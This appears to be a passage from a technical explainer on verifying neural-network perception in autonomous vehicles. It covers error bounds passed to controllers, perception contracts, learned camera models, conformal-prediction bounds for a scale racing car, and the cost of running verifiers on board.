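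Even these networks are small by current standards. The survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) notes that perception networks can have billions of parameters, and considers most realistic, state-of-the-art networks out of reach of formal verification.

### Passing an error bound to the controller

VNN-COMP tests a network's outputs in isolation. Sasaki (2026) contrasts it with an category of ARCH-COMP, another contest, where the network controls a moving system and its outputs affect its later inputs. A claim about a vehicle needs this second kind of analysis, called closed-loop verification.

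One approach is to bound the perception error and treat it as a disturbance to the controller. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and let the perception model report x + v, where v is the error. At each step the controller steers back by a fifth of the reported distance, so the next position is

x − 0.2(x + v) = 0.8x − 0.2v.

If the perception error never exceeds η, a car that starts within r of the lane centre will be within 0.8r + 0.2η of it after one step, so it never gets farther from the centre than the larger of r and η. If the car has half a metre to spare on each side and starts within 0.3 metres of the centre, it stays in its lane as long as the perception error is at most half a metre.

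*Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning with matrices to an electric motor whose speed and current must both stay between −0.5 and 0.5. With estimation errors of up to 0.05, it proves three of four controllers safe for 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds. It does not prove the fourth safe, although that controller would also eventually have settled the motor. When the analysis is repeated for one of the three with larger errors, the proof fails at 0.1.

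Wang and colleagues tested the perception half of the experiment separately, using a small network that identifies whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They bounded how much the network's output could change when each pixel changed by up to 0.01. For the simplest version, the average bound was about 0.1. They left joining the two halves of the experiment to future work.

The method also assumes that the perception model makes no error on an undisturbed image. A robustness proof bounds how far a disturbance can move the output from its value on that image, but that value may be wrong. A model that always places the car 0.6 metres too far to the right is stable, yet in the lane example it would steer the car 0.6 metres left of centre, over the line.

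### Perception contracts

A perception contract bounds the difference between the estimate and the truth. Mitra and colleagues describe a two-part procedure:

- Conformance: find a relation between the true state and the estimate that fits the recorded behaviour of the perception model.
- Correctness: prove that the vehicle is safe with any estimate that the relation allows.

The bound on perception error can depend on where the vehicle is. In the lane example, suppose the error is at most 0.1 + 0.5|x| metres when the car is |x| metres from the centre, so perception can get worse as the car moves away from it. After one step, the car is at most 0.9|x| + 0.02 metres from the centre, and it eventually settles within 0.2 metres of it. With a single bound for the whole lane, which would have to allow the largest error of 0.35 metres, we could prove only that the car settles within 0.35 metres.

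A neural network verifier can't check whether the perception model conforms to the contract, because the contract refers to the car's true position, which the pixels don't contain. Engineers have to compare the contract with labelled data, which are easy to get from a simulator but expensive to collect on a road. For an automated landing system, researchers narrowed the range of light levels and sun angles until both parts of the procedure succeeded. Mitra and colleagues stress that such guarantees hold only while the vehicle stays within a narrow set of operating conditions.

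Contracts of this form suit distances and angles, where a controller can tolerate small errors, but not missed pedestrians. For class labels, researchers estimate how often the model confuses each pair of classes and use these rates to compute the probability that the vehicle reaches an unsafe state. That probability depends on how errors are correlated over time. If a detector misses pedestrians in 10 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the same person five frames in a row is 1 in 100,000, but if one kind of coat causes all the misses, the probability is 1 in 10.

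### Models of the camera

A verifier could also analyze the whole control loop if it had a model of how the camera turns the vehicle's position into an image. The input set would then contain positions, which have only a few dimensions, instead of images with thousands of pixels.

Some researchers build this model from geometry. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that represents the surroundings as triangles and groups all the positions from which the camera would take exactly the same picture. The method took about an hour on an artificial road scene with 800 triangle edges.

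Others train a neural network to generate the pictures. Earlier versions also took random numbers as input to make the pictures more varied, so the verifier had to consider many pictures the real camera would never take. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the random numbers. During training, they gave more weight to the pixels that most affect the controller, which they found by covering small patches of each picture and measuring how much the controller's action changed.

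They tested the result on a simulated braking car and three standard control problems. The computed range of possible safety margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the earlier kind of model. On a four-variable cart-pole, they also chose where to split the set of starting states by how much each split would change the controller's actions. This left an undecided share of 8.18 per cent, compared with 21.88 per cent when they halved every dimension.

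These proofs apply to the control loop with the learned camera. Extending them to the real camera requires a separate bound on how much the controller's actions would differ on real images. A learned camera also generates images only of the conditions it was trained on, so a proof that uses one trained in clear weather provides no evidence about safety in rain.

### A statistical bound on a racing car's perception

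*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., December 2025) uses conformal prediction to bound perception errors from recorded examples, and combines this with reachability analysis on a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner.

The car measures its surroundings with 21 laser beams. A neural network and a filter estimate how far the car is from a reference path and how far its heading is off. Ten times a second, the controller steers 15 degrees to one side or the other, depending on the sign of the combined error. The analysis has five steps:

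1. Record 4,000 runs of 50 time steps each, with the true state and the estimate at every step. Set aside 2,000 runs for the final test.
2. Use 1,000 of the others to divide the track into boxes. A search algorithm places the cuts so that the error bounds are small where the car spends most time and early in the run, because early errors have longer to grow. The main result uses nine regions.
3. Use the remaining 1,000 runs to set a bound for each region. For every run, take the largest error inside the region, and sort these values. If the region's allowed chance of failure is α, the bound is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where N is the number of runs.
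4. Add up the chances of failure. The nine values of α total 5 per cent, so a new run stays within all the bounds with a probability of at least 95 per cent.
5. Compute every state the car could reach if its perception were wrong by any amount up to the local bound.

If the nine regions shared the 5 per cent equally, each would have an α of 0.56 per cent. With 1,000 runs, the bound would be the 996th smallest value, or the fifth largest. A new run from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so the probability that it exceeds the bound is at most 5 in 1,001, or 0.5 per cent.

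In step 5, the controller could steer either way whenever the possible estimates include zero, so the number of cases multiplies. Geng and colleagues merged similar cases whenever there were more than 300. After 212.5 hours of computation, they proved that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls. In the final test, 97.5 per cent of the runs stayed within the error bounds. Merging down to 100 cases gave the same distance in 109.4 hours, while merging down to 25 took 49.3 hours but reduced the proven distance to 8.99 centimetres.

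Dividing the track helps modestly here. An earlier method that sets a separate bound for each moment in time proved a distance of up to 19.99 centimetres, about one centimetre less.

The guarantee allows up to one run in twenty to leave the computed set. Leaving the set doesn't necessarily mean a crash, but this is a high rate for a single corner. A lower rate requires more data, because a region's α can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1). To reduce the total to one in a million with nine equal regions, the team would need about 9 million recorded runs. At five seconds each, that is 17 months of continuous driving around one corner. The number of runs needed is roughly inversely proportional to the allowed rate, as is the test mileage that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

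New runs must also come from the same source as the recorded ones. In a second experiment, a simulated car used camera pictures to climb a hill. Geng and colleagues blurred the pictures in both the runs used to set the bounds and the test runs. The bounds held in about 95 per cent of test runs, even though the network had been trained only on sharp pictures. Bounds set on sharp pictures would have carried no guarantee for blurred ones.

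The method needs only recorded errors, not a robustness proof, so it would work just as well with a neural ODE. A robustness proof could still complement it. If recorded data bound the usual error at 0.3 metres and a verifier proves that sensor noise adds at most 0.05 metres, the controller has to tolerate an error of 0.35 metres.

### What local proofs are useful for

A developer can use local proofs to find fragile inputs. When NNV 2.0 certifies 49 out of 50 digit images, the developer can inspect the remaining one first. If an attack finds a small change that alters its label, the developer can add similar images to the training data.

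Proofs also help to compare models, such as CNODE-S and CNODE-L, which is less accurate but more often certified. The comparison has to use the same verifier and images, because the scores also depend on how tight the bounds are.

Local analysis is more informative when it focuses on driving situations in which a wrong perception output would turn a safe outcome into an unsafe one. One approach in Mitra and colleagues' survey first finds these situations, then searches for inputs that cause such an output. Researchers have used it on driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters, but it doesn't prove that no failures exist.

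A failed check could also trigger a fallback during operation. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of aircraft taxiing in which local checks filtered out suspect inputs and made the whole system safer. False alarms limit this use. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and 2 per cent of them fail the check, there is an alarm every five seconds on average. The vehicle would have to wait for several failures in a row before falling back, or respond mildly to each one.

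### Running the verifier on board

A verifier checking every image from that camera would have a tenth of a second for each. On a 16-core desktop computer, the measured times range from 0.83 seconds per image for TNODEV's fast mode to 166 seconds for NNV 2.0. The tools would have to run between 8 and 1,700 times as fast, probably on a less powerful computer. Even then, they would handle only images of 28 by 28 pixels.

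A plankton robot has more time, because it only has to decide where to go next. Sayed (2026) gives adaptive mission planning as the purpose of future verification on embedded hardware. Before returning to a dense patch, the robot could verify a random sample of 30 objects from it. TNODEV's fast mode takes 2.2 seconds per image for CNODE-S, so at that speed the sample would take just over a minute. Real plankton images are larger and may take longer.

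Engineers can do some of the verification before the mission. For a linear block, the matrix that maps the starting state to the end state depends only on the learned weights, so they can compute it once and use it for every picture. A network with a proven limit on how fast its scores can change needs even less computation. For each picture, the robot only has to divide the leading class's margin by that limit to find how large a disturbance the label can withstand. But training a network to have a low limit usually reduces its accuracy.

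The vehicle also needs a safe response to a failed check. A survey robot can surface or keep to its planned route, but a car that brakes hard whenever a proof fails would endanger the traffic behind it.
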